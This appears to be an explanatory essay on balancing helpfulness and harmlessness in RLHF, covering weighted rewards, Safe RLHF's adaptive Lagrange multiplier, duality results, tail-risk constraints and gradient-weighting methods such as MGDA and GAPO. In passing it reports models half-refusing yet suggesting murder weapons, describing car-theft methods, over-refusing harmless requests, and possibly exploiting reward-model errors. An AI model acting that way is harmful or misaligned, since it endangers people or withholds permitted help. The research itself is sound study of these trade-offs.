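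The objection is stronger for a dialogue model because users can ask again. If each response is independently unsafe with probability one half, someone who tries five times gets at least one unsafe answer 97% of the time. The average safety score of 5 is a poor measure of how likely a persistent user is to get an unsafe answer.

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes two ways of judging a policy with a utility function u, which turns a set of scores into one number. One can apply u to the average scores, or apply it to each outcome and then average. Let u be the lower of the two scores:

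| | Average scores | u of the average | Average of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | (5, 5) | **5** | 0 |
| Always C | (4, 4) | 4 | **4** |

The mixture wins by one method and C wins by the other. For a weighted sum, both methods always give the same number, so no choice of weights can express a preference for consistent answers. (Objectives based on the lower score have problems of their own, which a later section discusses.)

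A weighted sum can favor middling answers when varied ones would be more useful. Takakura and colleagues give an example in which a response is a number y between 0 and 1, with rewards 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². With equal weights, the best policy always answers 0.5 and scores 0.75 on each reward, while answering 0 half the time and 1 half the time averages only 0.5 on each. They consider the middling policy a poor result because they want users to be able to sample several responses and pick the one that suits them, which requires the responses to differ.

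In both examples, whether the policy is middling or extreme depends on the shape of the scores, which the developer can change. Replacing each score in the first example with its square root turns A into (3.16, 0), B into (0, 3.16) and C into (2, 2). The ranking on each score stays the same, but C now has the highest total for any w between about 0.37 and 0.63, because the square root makes the first few points of helpfulness or safety count for more than the last few. A developer who wants C can therefore use a weighted sum with fixed weights, provided the scores reflect how much each additional point matters.

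### Gains that pay for losses

Training logs often show the total reward as a single curve, which can rise even when one score falls, as long as the other rises by more. In the *VC-Soup* results, for example, the plain merge totals 1.61 with equal weights, compared with −0.18 for the model trained only for helpfulness. These totals don't show that the merge's helpfulness score is almost a third lower.

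Smaller trade-offs are easier to overlook. Lu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With GRPO and equal starting weights, one of their adaptive methods had lower average accuracy than fixed weights (82.5% versus 83.2%) but higher clarity (95.5% versus 93.5%), and responses were almost the same length. An equally weighted sum is higher for the adaptive method, but people who use the model for its answers may not consider that an improvement. Lu and colleagues report each objective separately, so readers can judge the trade-off themselves.

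Separate curves for helpfulness and cost are not always enough. The next table shows invented scores for a policy before and after further training, on equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts.

| Prompts | R before | R after | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 4 | 1 | −3 | −5 |
| Harmful | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

After the training, the policy refuses many harmless requests and complies with many harmful ones. It is worse in both respects, but neither average has changed. The total R − νC is 2 + 2ν before and after, so the change can't be detected from the total at any value of ν.

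The cancellation is exact only because the numbers were chosen that way. In practice, partial cancellation is more likely. The remedy is to record both scores for each kind of prompt. Bai and colleagues detected their policy's imbalance by comparing the two kinds of prompt. Even with separate scores, the average for harmful prompts can look safe when a few responses are severely harmful, a problem the next section covers.

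Summary numbers for whole sets of policies have a similar weakness. Researchers often compare Pareto fronts by hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. A dominated policy doesn't change this region, so two good policies have the same hypervolume with or without eight dominated ones. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the share of policies that no other policy in the set dominates. This share matters because a user who asks for a particular balance gets a single policy, which may be a dominated one.

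### A value judgement in a settings file

Papers usually list ν among the training settings, next to the learning rate and batch size. But people with different values may disagree about ν even when they accept all the measurements, whereas they can agree on whether a learning rate is good by looking at how well training works.

The three policies that Mu and colleagues compared are an example. Suppose avoiding one percentage point of unsafe content is worth as much as avoiding v percentage points of over-refusal. The last column shows for which values of v each policy is the best of the three.

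| Policy trained with | Avoids unsafe content | Avoids over-refusal | Best if v is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 93.6% | 98.1% | below 0.3 |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | between 0.3 and 4.6 |
| Human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | above 4.6 |

The policy trained with written rules scores better over a wide range of weights, and many people would therefore choose it. Someone who thinks one unsafe answer is as bad as ten needless refusals would still choose the policy trained on human comparisons, and no further experiment would prove them wrong.

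Zhong and colleagues show the effect of such a choice on a single request by asking their model how cars can be stolen, under five different settings of the weights. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model refused. With a quarter of the weight on helpfulness, it named general kinds of theft, and with half, it described some of the tools and methods thieves use. Choosing a weight between 0 and 1 therefore also means deciding whether a chatbot should give that answer, which is a question about crime and public information.

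Differences in scale between reward models can also unintentionally change the balance between helpfulness and safety. Zhong and colleagues had to multiply the outputs of their reward models by 5 to match the scale of an open-source one.

Roijers and colleagues explain that weights are hard to choose in advance because people must judge hypothetical trade-offs, which is harder than choosing between actual alternatives. Their example is a train line that would spoil a beautiful view. Economists could put a price on the view by measuring how much value nearby houses lose, but the people deciding may find it unnatural to express their preferences this way, especially if they are a committee whose members disagree. Roijers and colleagues suggest computing a range of good policies first and letting people choose among them. For a dialogue model, that would mean showing the decision-makers responses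 from several trained models before asking them to choose a weight.

Gans adds that regulations, safety policies and a company's priorities change, which is a reason to keep the balance adjustable after training. But Gans shows that building a preference in can work better when making the choice well would take people too much effort. Few users would want to set ν before asking a chatbot a question, so developers will usually have to choose for them. Developers can at least publish the trade-off as a figure that people outside the company can understand and dispute. In the results above, moving from the helpfulness-only policy to the one trained on human safety comparisons adds about 2.1 percentage points of over-refusal for each point of unsafe content avoided.

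## Adjusting the safety weight to meet a limit on harm

Developers can state a limit on harm more easily than they can decide how much helpfulness to trade for less harm, so Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, has them set a limit on average cost, its measure of harm. The algorithm then raises or lowers the safety weight during training to meet that limit.

### From a limit to a weight

Ideally, every response to every prompt would have a cost of 0 or less. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead:

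maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ −d

The limit is −d, so with d = 3 the average cost has to be −3 or lower.

The Lagrangian method moves the condition into the objective with the help of a new variable λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

average R − λ · (average C + d), with λ ≥ 0

The aim is to find the policy that maximizes this expression's minimum over λ. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, so increasing λ lowers the expression without bound. If a policy meets the limit, the expression is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals average R. The best policy is therefore the most helpful one that meets the limit.

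Safe RLHF approximates this by alternating between updating the policy with λ held constant and updating λ with the policy held constant. During the policy update, λd is constant and can be dropped, which leaves R − λC as the objective, so the limit d affects the policy only through λ.

PPO estimates one advantage for the reward and another for the cost. Safe RLHF combines them as

(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ) = 1/(1 + λ) · A_R + λ/(1 + λ) · (−A_C)

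Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights in every policy update add up to 1. At λ = 1 helpfulness and safety get half each, and at λ = 4 safety gets 80%. Without the division, a rising λ would also make the updates larger. Dai and colleagues put half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost, so after the division its coefficient is β/2 for any λ.

### How λ moves

After each policy update, λ changes by the rule

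ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (mean cost + d)

The mean cost is a moving average over recent responses, and α is a learning rate. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive.

In the third round of training, α was 0.04, λ started at 1, and d was 3, which sets the limit on mean cost at −3. If the mean cost is 2, it exceeds the limit by 5 points, so ln λ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2 and λ becomes 1.22. If the mean cost then falls to −5, 2 points below the limit, ln λ drops by 0.04 × 1.22 × 2 = 0.10 and λ becomes 1.11. The safety share rises from 50% to 55%, then drops to 53%.

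The factor λ on the right-hand side makes the multiplier change slowly when it is small. Suppose the policy has been safe for a long time and λ has fallen to 0.1 when the mean cost jumps to 2. The next update raises λ only to 0.102. If the mean cost stays at 2, λ needs about 46 updates to return to 1, or about 500 if it starts from 0.01. A simpler rule, which adds α times the excess to λ itself and stops at zero, would need 5 updates in either case. A policy that becomes harmful late in training may therefore stay harmful for a while before the safety weight is large enough to correct it.

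Large multipliers have the opposite problem. If the mean cost stays at 2, λ goes from 1 to 6.3 in five updates and passes 1,700 in seven, when helpfulness has practically no influence. A cap on λ prevents this. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Safe RLHF as a baseline and capped λ at 10.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, each starting from the previous round's policy, with these settings:

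| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost (−d) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

An adaptive weight replaces ν with three other numbers that still have to be chosen by hand. One of them, the limit, is at least defined in terms of the policy's behaviour.

Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's after the third round. In pairwise comparisons, the final model's Elo score was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness, which correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

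When asked about the ideal murder weapon during red-teaming, the first-round model said that it could not answer, suggested a small concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun, and then said again that it could not answer. The third-round model simply refused. Dai and colleagues see such half-refusals as an intermediate stage in training a model to be both more helpful and more harmless.

In the third round, the policy's responses moved mainly towards higher reward while most stayed harmless. Dai and colleagues credit the adaptive weight, which decreases once the policy is safe enough. This is plausible, but between rounds they also collected new comparisons, trained new reward and cost models and added prompts that had led the previous policy to give harmful responses. The fall in harmful responses from 53% to 2% reflects the whole procedure, and a fixed weight might have achieved much of it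 with the same data.

### A fixed weight with the same optimum

In theory, a fixed weight can do just as well as an adaptive one. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a standard result called strong duality. It assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses and that at least one policy is strictly safer than the limit requires. Under these assumptions, there is a value λ* for which the best policy under the limit is also the best policy for the weighted sum R − λ*C, with the same KL penalty.

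The earlier question about how burglars open locks makes this concrete. It had three possible responses: a full guide (R = 4, C = 3), a general explanation (R = 2, C = −1) and a refusal (R = −1, C = −3). With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy for each fixed weight is:

| λ | Full guide | General explanation | Refusal | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 2.49 |
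| 0.5 | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| 0.663 | 30.5% | 58.5% | 11.0% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | −1.13 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 26.9% | 73.1% | −2.46 |

A developer who wants an average cost of at most 0 will get the same policy whether they impose that limit or train with a fixed weight of 0.663.

Average cost falls steadily as λ rises. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, the rate of this fall equals the variance of the cost among the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance can't be negative, so raising λ never raises average cost. They also call λ* a shadow price, an economist's term for the rate at which the best achievable objective falls as a constraint tightens. Here, tightening the limit by 0.1 would lower that objective by about 0.066.

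If a fixed weight has the same optimum, the main benefit of adapting the weight is that it searches for λ*, which nobody knows in advance. Safe RLHF adjusts the weight within one training run, whereas a sweep like the seven-weight one of Dai and colleagues requires a full run for each value. The search also has to be repeated whenever the prompts or the cost model change, as they did in each round.

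Adapting λ might also help during training, since a real network stops short of the optimum and the order in which it learns things could matter. Duality doesn't cover these effects. A direct test would be to repeat a Safe RLHF run with λ fixed from the start at the final value it reached in the original run.

Huang and colleagues point out that alternating updates may not converge to the best solution, even when there is only one. λ keeps rising while average cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the policy reaches the limit and then pushes cost below it. λ then falls, cost rises again, and the cycle can repeat. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) add that the usual guarantees for such methods cover only the average over all training steps, while developers release a single policy.

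### Solving for λ before training

Since λ* is a single number, a developer can search for it before training. For any λ, the best policy weights each of the starting policy's responses by exp((R − λC)/β). The developer can therefore estimate the best policy's average cost without training it, by applying these weights to responses sampled from the starting policy.

Huang and colleagues demonstrated this with 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts. They scored the responses once, solved for λ by gradient descent on a smooth convex function of one variable, and then trained the policy once with λ fixed. The same scores can be reused for other limits and other values of β. Chittepu and colleagues instead find λ by binary search. In the locks example with a limit of 0, a λ of 0.5 leaves the average cost too high and 1 makes it lower than necessary. The midpoint, 0.75, also makes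 it lower than necessary, and halving the interval further leads to 0.663. Chittepu and colleagues then use R − λC to choose among several sampled responses without training the model. This performed nearly as well as methods that train it.

In Huang and colleagues' version, the trained policy must be safer than the starting policy by a chosen margin on average. Because this limit is relative, the cost scale doesn't need a fixed zero, and a cost model trained only on comparisons is good enough. But if the starting policy is very harmful, the trained policy can meet the limit and still be harmful.

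The samples also limit how accurate the estimate of λ can be. At a low β such as 0.1, small differences in score become very large differences in weight, so one or two of the 128 responses can determine the result for a prompt. If the best policy relies on careful answers that the starting policy almost never gives, the samples will rarely include them. The trained policy may also fall short of the ideal one, and its average cost will then miss the target. An adaptive λ avoids this problem because it responds to the costs of the policy being trained.

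### When the starting model already meets the limit

Li and colleagues reported a disappointing result with Safe RLHF. They started from a version of Mistral-7B that was already fairly safe, using the reward and cost models that Dai's team had released. The first two columns are average scores on test prompts:

| | Helpfulness | Average cost | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | −1.78 | 69.2% |
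| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | −1.83 | 68.4% |
| Trained for helpfulness only | 9.52 | 11.77 | 38.9% |

Safe RLHF more than doubled the helpfulness score but left safety unchanged. Li and colleagues suspect that λ fell quickly because the model was already close to meeting the constraint, so safety received too little weight. They conclude that Safe RLHF may stop improving the safety of a model that is somewhat safe but not safe enough.

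The settings fit this explanation. The limit was 0, and the starting model met it with 1.78 points to spare. With the learning rate of 0.01, a margin that large halves λ in about 56 updates.

But the problem came mostly from the limit. A model can meet a limit of 0 while giving harmful answers almost a third of the time, and Safe RLHF did enforce that limit. Training for helpfulness alone raised the average cost to 11.77, while Safe RLHF kept it at −1.83. With the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds, the starting model would have been 1.22 points over, and λ would have risen from the first update.

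The method was also partly at fault, because λ was still too high for the limit at the end of the run. The run ended 1.83 points below the limit, and an ideal optimiser would have used that room to make the policy more helpful. The final λ was too low only if the goal was more safety than the limit required.

In general, a fixed ν rewards every reduction in cost, however safe the policy already is, while a limit gives no credit for reducing cost below it. A developer who sets a limit therefore has to guess in advance how low the average cost could reasonably go. Measuring the starting model's average cost before setting the limit takes little effort and would have exposed the problem here.

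### Safe averages and rare harms

A limit on average cost can still allow harmful responses. In the locks example, the best policy has an average cost of exactly 0 but still gives the full guide to burglary 30.5% of the time. Its harmless responses offset the cost of the guide in the average.

Rare, severe harms are even easier to miss. Suppose 99 of a policy's 100 responses have a cost of −4 and the last, a harmful one, has a cost of 20. The average is −3.76, which meets a limit of −3. A policy whose 100 responses all have a cost of −3.5 has a slightly worse average, although none of its responses is harmful. Making safe answers look even safer can therefore offset a dangerous one. A cost model trained on comparisons adds to the problem, because a catastrophic answer may score only a little higher than an ordinary bad one.

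One line of work makes the limit on the average more reliable. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, worry that a policy may meet the limit on the sampled responses by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains with a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

mean cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ limit

and then tests the policy on prompts set aside beforehand. The test computes an upper bound that the true average cost exceeds with probability at most δ, such as 10%. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" in place of a model.

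Suppose the limit is 0 and the test responses have a mean cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 prompts, the upper bound on the mean cost is −0.10, so the policy passes. The bound rises to 0.12 with 400 prompts, and the policy fails because there is too little evidence that it is safe.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B once at each of five limits. Both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's responses more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 of 100 comparisons and less helpful in 30. It judged them more harmless in 46 and less harmless in 29. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, all 30 runs produced a policy that met the limit.

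The guarantee still applies to the average cost. The pessimistic constraint discourages outliers a little. With K = 0.5, the policy with one response at 20 would come to −2.57 and break the limit of −3, while the uniform policy would pass. But unusually *safe* responses also raise the standard deviation. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training, but people trying to provoke the model will not. Because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, the test can show that the average is below a given number, but not that this number separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

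RAD, from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), deals with the tail directly by comparing the trained policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's. Suppose we sort the costs of many responses from each policy, from the safest response to the most harmful. If the trained policy's cost is no higher at any position in the list, its distribution is better in the sense called first-order stochastic dominance. This condition is stricter than requiring the average cost to be no higher, since an average can hide a worse tail.

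Full dominance is hard to optimise, so RAD uses a softer condition, which requires the average improvement over all positions to reach a set level κ. Developers can give the worst responses more weight in this average. One option, called CVaR, counts only the worst responses, such as the worst 5%. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the condition, as in Safe RLHF.

A policy can meet the softer condition even if its worst responses become more harmful, because positions where the trained policy is worse count as zero instead of being subtracted. Suppose the reference policy has 99 responses with a harm score of 0 and one with a score of 10, and the trained policy has 99 at −12 and one at 30. The average improvement is 11.88, which satisfies the κ of 10 used in the experiments, although the worst score has risen from 10 to 30. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if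 such reversals vanish, and say that they typically shrink towards zero by the end of training. Putting all the weight on the worst 1% would also rule out this case.

The experiments compared Safe RLHF with seven RAD variants, each using a different weighting of responses, on Qwen2.5-3B. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. Five RAD variants did better, with CVaR highest at 97%, and two did worse. The CVaR variant had lower costs than Safe RLHF among the worst responses but a higher average cost, so reducing the worst costs does not necessarily reduce the average. It was also less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the exponential weighting better in 28% of comparisons and Safe RLHF better in 20%, with the rest tied. Weighting all responses equally brought no advantage over Safe RLHF (38% against 40%). The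 modest gain therefore seems to come from giving more weight to the worst responses.

Pandit and colleagues do without a changing multiplier. Their objective is

average R − λ · max(0, average C − limit)

with a constant λ. The penalty disappears once the policy meets the limit, so in effect the safety weight switches between λ and zero.

They prove that a large λ keeps violations small. Suppose the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by v. It must score at least as well on the objective as the best policy that meets the limit, so its penalty λv can't be larger than its lead in average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, that lead is at most R_max, so v is at most R_max/λ. (The theorem allows rewards down to −R_max, which could double the lead and the bound.) For rewards between 0 and 10, a λ of 100 guarantees a violation of at most 0.1.

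Under strong duality, if the penalty applies only to harm above the limit, any λ above the shadow price λ* gives the same best policy, because exceeding the limit never increases the penalized reward. In the locks example, this penalty with λ = 2 gives the optimal refusal rate of 11%, while an ordinary fixed weight of 2 gives 73%. A developer therefore needs only a rough upper estimate of λ*, which is an advantage over an ordinary fixed weight.

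Despite the name *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the theorem's bound does not certify the models that Pandit and colleagues trained, because they used a moderate λ and did not calculate R_max. They also state that the method enforces safety in expectation and not for each response, so the problem of rare harms remains. Human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, but the team had also replaced the cost model from Safe RLHF, which they had found reacted to keywords. For example, it gave an unsafe score to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith. The improvement may be due as much to the new cost model as to the fixed penalty.

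### Lagrange multipliers with GRPO

Safe RLHF uses PPO. If a multiplier is combined with GRPO instead, GRPO's normalisation can undo the multiplier's intended effect, as Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*.

Suppose λ has fallen until safety has a share of only 10%. In one group, all responses are equally helpful and one is unsafe. If GRPO adds the scores first, the total varies only because of the safety term. Dividing by its standard deviation scales that term up to full size, as if safety had a share of 100%. In a group where helpfulness varies widely, the same λ may have almost no effect. Girgis and colleagues show that a multiplier's effective size is

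λ · (standard deviation of the cost) / (standard deviation of the total)

The denominator contains every multiplier, so changing one also changes the influence of the others. To avoid this, they normalise the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers, as in GDPO. They also make the weights add up to 1, which with a single constraint amounts to Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ.

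In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava or running low on battery at most 1% of the time. With the scores added before normalising them, violations fell to nearly zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With each score normalised separately, the violation rates rose towards the permitted 1% and training was more stable.

They then trained a vision-language model to drive, with a target of staying on the drivable area in 99% of scenes. The model did so in 78.9% of scenes before reinforcement learning, 88.7% after training that added before normalising, and 92.8% after training that normalised before adding. When they added first, the multiplier came close to its maximum and the policy still missed the target. On school mathematics, they rewarded short answers and treated correctness as a constraint. A 7-billion-parameter model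 answered 73.1% correctly when they added first and 88.7% when they normalised first. PPO with a multiplier remained competitive, with 89.1% on both drivable area and mathematics.

*SafeDojo* (2026) also uses separately normalised advantages and a Lagrange multiplier, but applies them to robot control. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a similar algorithm, SAFETY-GRPO, from game theory. SAFETY-GRPO rewards each response with −λ times its cost and raises or lowers λ according to the constraint.

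The driving and mathematics experiments didn't involve harmful requests, but one of their design choices would suit dialogue well. Girgis and colleagues count each violation as 1 and anything else as 0, so the limit is a rate, such as violations in 1% of responses. A policy can't meet such a limit by making safe answers even safer. In the locks example, a 1% limit on full guides would rule out the policy that gives them 30.5% of the time. However, a terrible answer counts the same as a mildly bad one.

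Raising the multiplier λ also can't restore the safety signal that separate normalisation loses when every response in a group is unsafe, because that signal is zero whatever the value of λ. Those responses still count towards the violation rate, which pushes λ up. On prompts where the policy is always unsafe, the safety weight could therefore rise to its maximum without making any of the responses safer.

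## Setting the weights from gradients

A Lagrange multiplier responds to the average harm in the policy's responses. Another family of methods sets the weights using gradients, which describe how a small change in the policy's parameters would affect each score. These methods don't require a limit on harm, which makes them easier to set up but is also their main weakness.

### One gradient per objective

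A gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast a score would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Ordinary training computes one gradient, from the combined reward. A developer can instead compute two from the same batch of responses. Multiplying ∇ log π(y | x) by the helpfulness advantage gives g₁, and multiplying it by the safety advantage gives g₂. In the simplest algorithms, training on a weighted reward moves the parameters along w₁g₁ + w₂g₂, so the weights chosen at each step determine how the two gradients are mixed.

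Suppose a policy has only two parameters, with gradients g₁ = (1, 0) for helpfulness and g₂ = (−0.5, 2) for safety. If training takes a small step in direction d, helpfulness rises by about the step size times the inner product g₁ · d, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. This inner product is called the first-order gain, and it is accurate only for small steps.

Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. Here it is −0.5, so a step along g₂ alone raises safety by 4.25 and lowers helpfulness by 0.5 (both times the step size). A mixture of the two gradients, with weights that add up to 1, still improves both scores if the helpfulness weight is between 0.34 and 0.89, so a fixed weight would often be good enough for this step.

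These conflicts are common. *NeuronGuard* (2026), a method for keeping models safe during fine-tuning, found that the gradients for the user's task and for safety had a negative inner product in a large fraction of training steps. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) describes the same conflict between accuracy and user interest, where adding the two gradients can interfere with a model's core abilities.

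Gradients can conflict even when the underlying values don't, because unrelated requests, like the two containing "kill", can depend on the same parameters.

The simplest remedy is to remove the conflicting part of one gradient. NeuronGuard picks a gradient at random and subtracts the component that points against the other. If it picks g₁, the corrected gradient is (0.94, 0.24), and adding g₂ gives gains of 0.44 for helpfulness and 4.25 for safety. If it picks g₂, the gains are 1 and 3.5. Choosing at random keeps the correction from always favoring the same objective, but it doesn't guarantee that both improve. If the safety gradient were three times as long, the update after correcting g₁ would lower helpfulness.

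### MGDA: the shortest combination

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, does guarantee an improvement in both, for a small enough step. It chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

minimise |w₁g₁ + w₂g₂|², with w₁ + w₂ = 1 and neither weight negative

Drawn as arrows from the origin, g₁ and g₂ end at two points, and every mixture of them ends somewhere on the line between those points. The shortest mixture ends at the point nearest the origin. If that point lies strictly between the two ends, the arrow to it meets the line at a right angle, and both gradients then have the same inner product with it. For two gradients, the weight on g₁ is

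w₁ = g₂ · (g₂ − g₁) / |g₂ − g₁|² = 4.75 / 6.25 = 0.76

The weight on g₂ is 0.24, the update is (0.64, 0.48), and each score gains 0.64.

If the shortest mixture has length zero, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions and no small step can improve both scores. The policy is then called Pareto stationary. Every Pareto optimal policy in this setting is stationary, but a stationary policy may be far from optimal, just as an ordinary training run can stall before reaching the best policy.

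Li and colleagues see MGDA's equal gains as a defect. If one objective is close to its best value and the other is far from it, MGDA limits the second to the pace of the first. The shortest mixture of the two gradients also tends to point more in the direction of the shorter one, and it can consist of that gradient alone when the longer one points in a similar direction.

### GAPO: rescaling the gradients first

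Li and colleagues' alternative, gradient-adaptive policy optimization (GAPO), divides each gradient by a power of its own length before looking for the shortest mixture:

gᵢ / |gᵢ|^p, with p = 1 or p = 2

They prove that, when both weights are positive, each score's gain is then proportional to |gᵢ|^p. In the example, g₁ has length 1 and g₂ has length 2.06. With p = 1, the gains are 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.78 for safety, a ratio of 2.06. With p = 2, they are 0.15 and 0.64, a ratio of 4.25. Both scores still improve, but safety improves faster because its gradient is longer.

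With p = 1, both rescaled gradients have length 1. The shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length is their midpoint, so for two objectives GAPO with p = 1 normalises the gradients and weights them equally. This resembles GDPO, which normalises scores instead of gradients.

### Lu and colleagues' rule: weighting by influence

Lu and colleagues, whose argument about dents in the Pareto front came up earlier, carry the weights over from one step to the next. For each objective they compute

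Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂)

then multiply its weight by exp(ηIᵢ/μ) and rescale the weights to add up to 1. Here η is a learning rate, and μ controls how strongly the weights stay near their previous values. Iᵢ is the squared length of an objective's own gradient plus its inner product with the other gradient. An objective gains weight if its gradient is long and if improving it also helps the other objective.

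In the example, I₁ is 0.5 and I₂ is 3.75. With η/μ = 0.1, weights that start equal become 0.42 for helpfulness and 0.58 for safety. If the gradients stayed the same, the safety weight would keep growing, and from the third update on, training would lower helpfulness. Unlike MGDA, this rule doesn't guarantee that every score improves.

Lu and colleagues derive their rule by asking which weights would most improve the unweighted sum of all the objectives at the next step. They approximate the step's effect as linear and add a penalty for moving the weights too far. Their rule therefore still relies on a fixed weighted sum, in which a point on each objective counts equally.

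The derivation also doesn't show that the new weights give a better direction. For a step of given length, the direction that most increases the sum of the two objectives is g₁ + g₂, which equal weights already give. Shifting the weights to 0.42 and 0.58 raises the predicted total gain from 2.13 to 2.39, but only because it makes the step 13% longer. The gain per unit of length is slightly lower. The method may still work well for other reasons, such as the order in which a network learns things.

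Lu and colleagues also prove that the ratio of any two weights stays bounded if the learning rates shrink fast enough for their sum to converge. The bound prevents any weight from shrinking to zero relative to another, but it grows exponentially with the squared size of the gradients, so it still allows very unequal weights.

### Small gradients and large gradients

The next table compares the rules on the same two gradients. For GAPO, the shares are the weights on the original gradients after rescaling. The updates have different lengths, so the ratio between the two gains matters more than their size.

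| Rule | Helpfulness share | Safety share | Helpfulness gain | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 76% | 24% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 67% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| Lu and colleagues | 42% | 58% | 0.13 | 2.26 |

Relative to equal weights, MGDA gives more weight to the objective with the smaller gradient, while Lu and colleagues' rule gives more to the one with the larger gradient. MGDA assumes that a one-point gain is worth the same on either score and that neither score should improve faster than the other. Lu and colleagues assume that an objective with a large gradient is one the policy has not yet learned well, so it should get more weight.

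A gradient can also be large just because its reward is measured on a larger scale. Doubling every safety score doubles g₂ without changing anything about the responses. MGDA's safety share then falls from 24% to 10%, while Lu and colleagues' rises from 58% to 83%. GAPO with p = 1 is unaffected because normalising cancels the change of scale, which is probably the best argument for GAPO.

Noise also makes gradients longer, because training estimates each gradient from a limited batch and random errors add to its average squared length. Even if a reward measured nothing, its estimated gradient would have a positive squared length in every batch, which would push its weight up under Lu and colleagues' rule. MGDA would tend to lower the weight of a noisy reward, which is safer if the reward is useless but a drawback if it is a good measure of a rare harm.

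### GAPO on helpfulness and harmlessness

Li and colleagues compared GAPO with other methods in the same set-up as their Safe RLHF test. The scores below are for held-out prompts from the training dataset, and harmlessness is the negative of the average cost.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
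| Mirror-descent weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

The model trained on safety alone refused most prompts. Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on both scores, although the gains were mostly in harmlessness. The comparison with Safe RLHF is less informative because Safe RLHF's limit was so loose.

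The mirror-descent row shows the method from *Optimizing Language Models with Fair and Stable Reward Composition in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiahui Li and colleagues, 2024), which treats the total reward as a weighted sum and alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. Mirror descent is an optimisation technique suited to quantities that must stay positive and add up to 1, as the weights must. Lu and colleagues' rule also uses it, multiplying the weights by exponentials and then rescaling them. In this test both weights started at one half. The method roughly tied with MGDA here and beat it on both scores on Anthropic's dataset, which suggests that MGDA's more elaborate search for a common direction helped little.

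These scores come from the same reward and cost models used in training, so a policy could score well by exploiting their errors. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, GAPO with p = 1 scored 12.56, while the model trained on helpfulness alone scored 9.44. Safety training may help on these prompts, or the reward model may give higher scores to something about the style.

As a partial check, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each trained model's responses with the starting model's, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 red-teaming prompts for harmlessness. GAPO with p = 1 beat Safe RLHF and was competitive with each single-objective model on the objective that model was trained for. It also clearly beat GAPO with p = 2, although the two versions had similar reward-model scores. Given a prompt requesting a veiled insult about someone's appearance, the safety-only model refused in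 stilted language, while GAPO with p = 1 declined and suggested ways to compliment the person instead.

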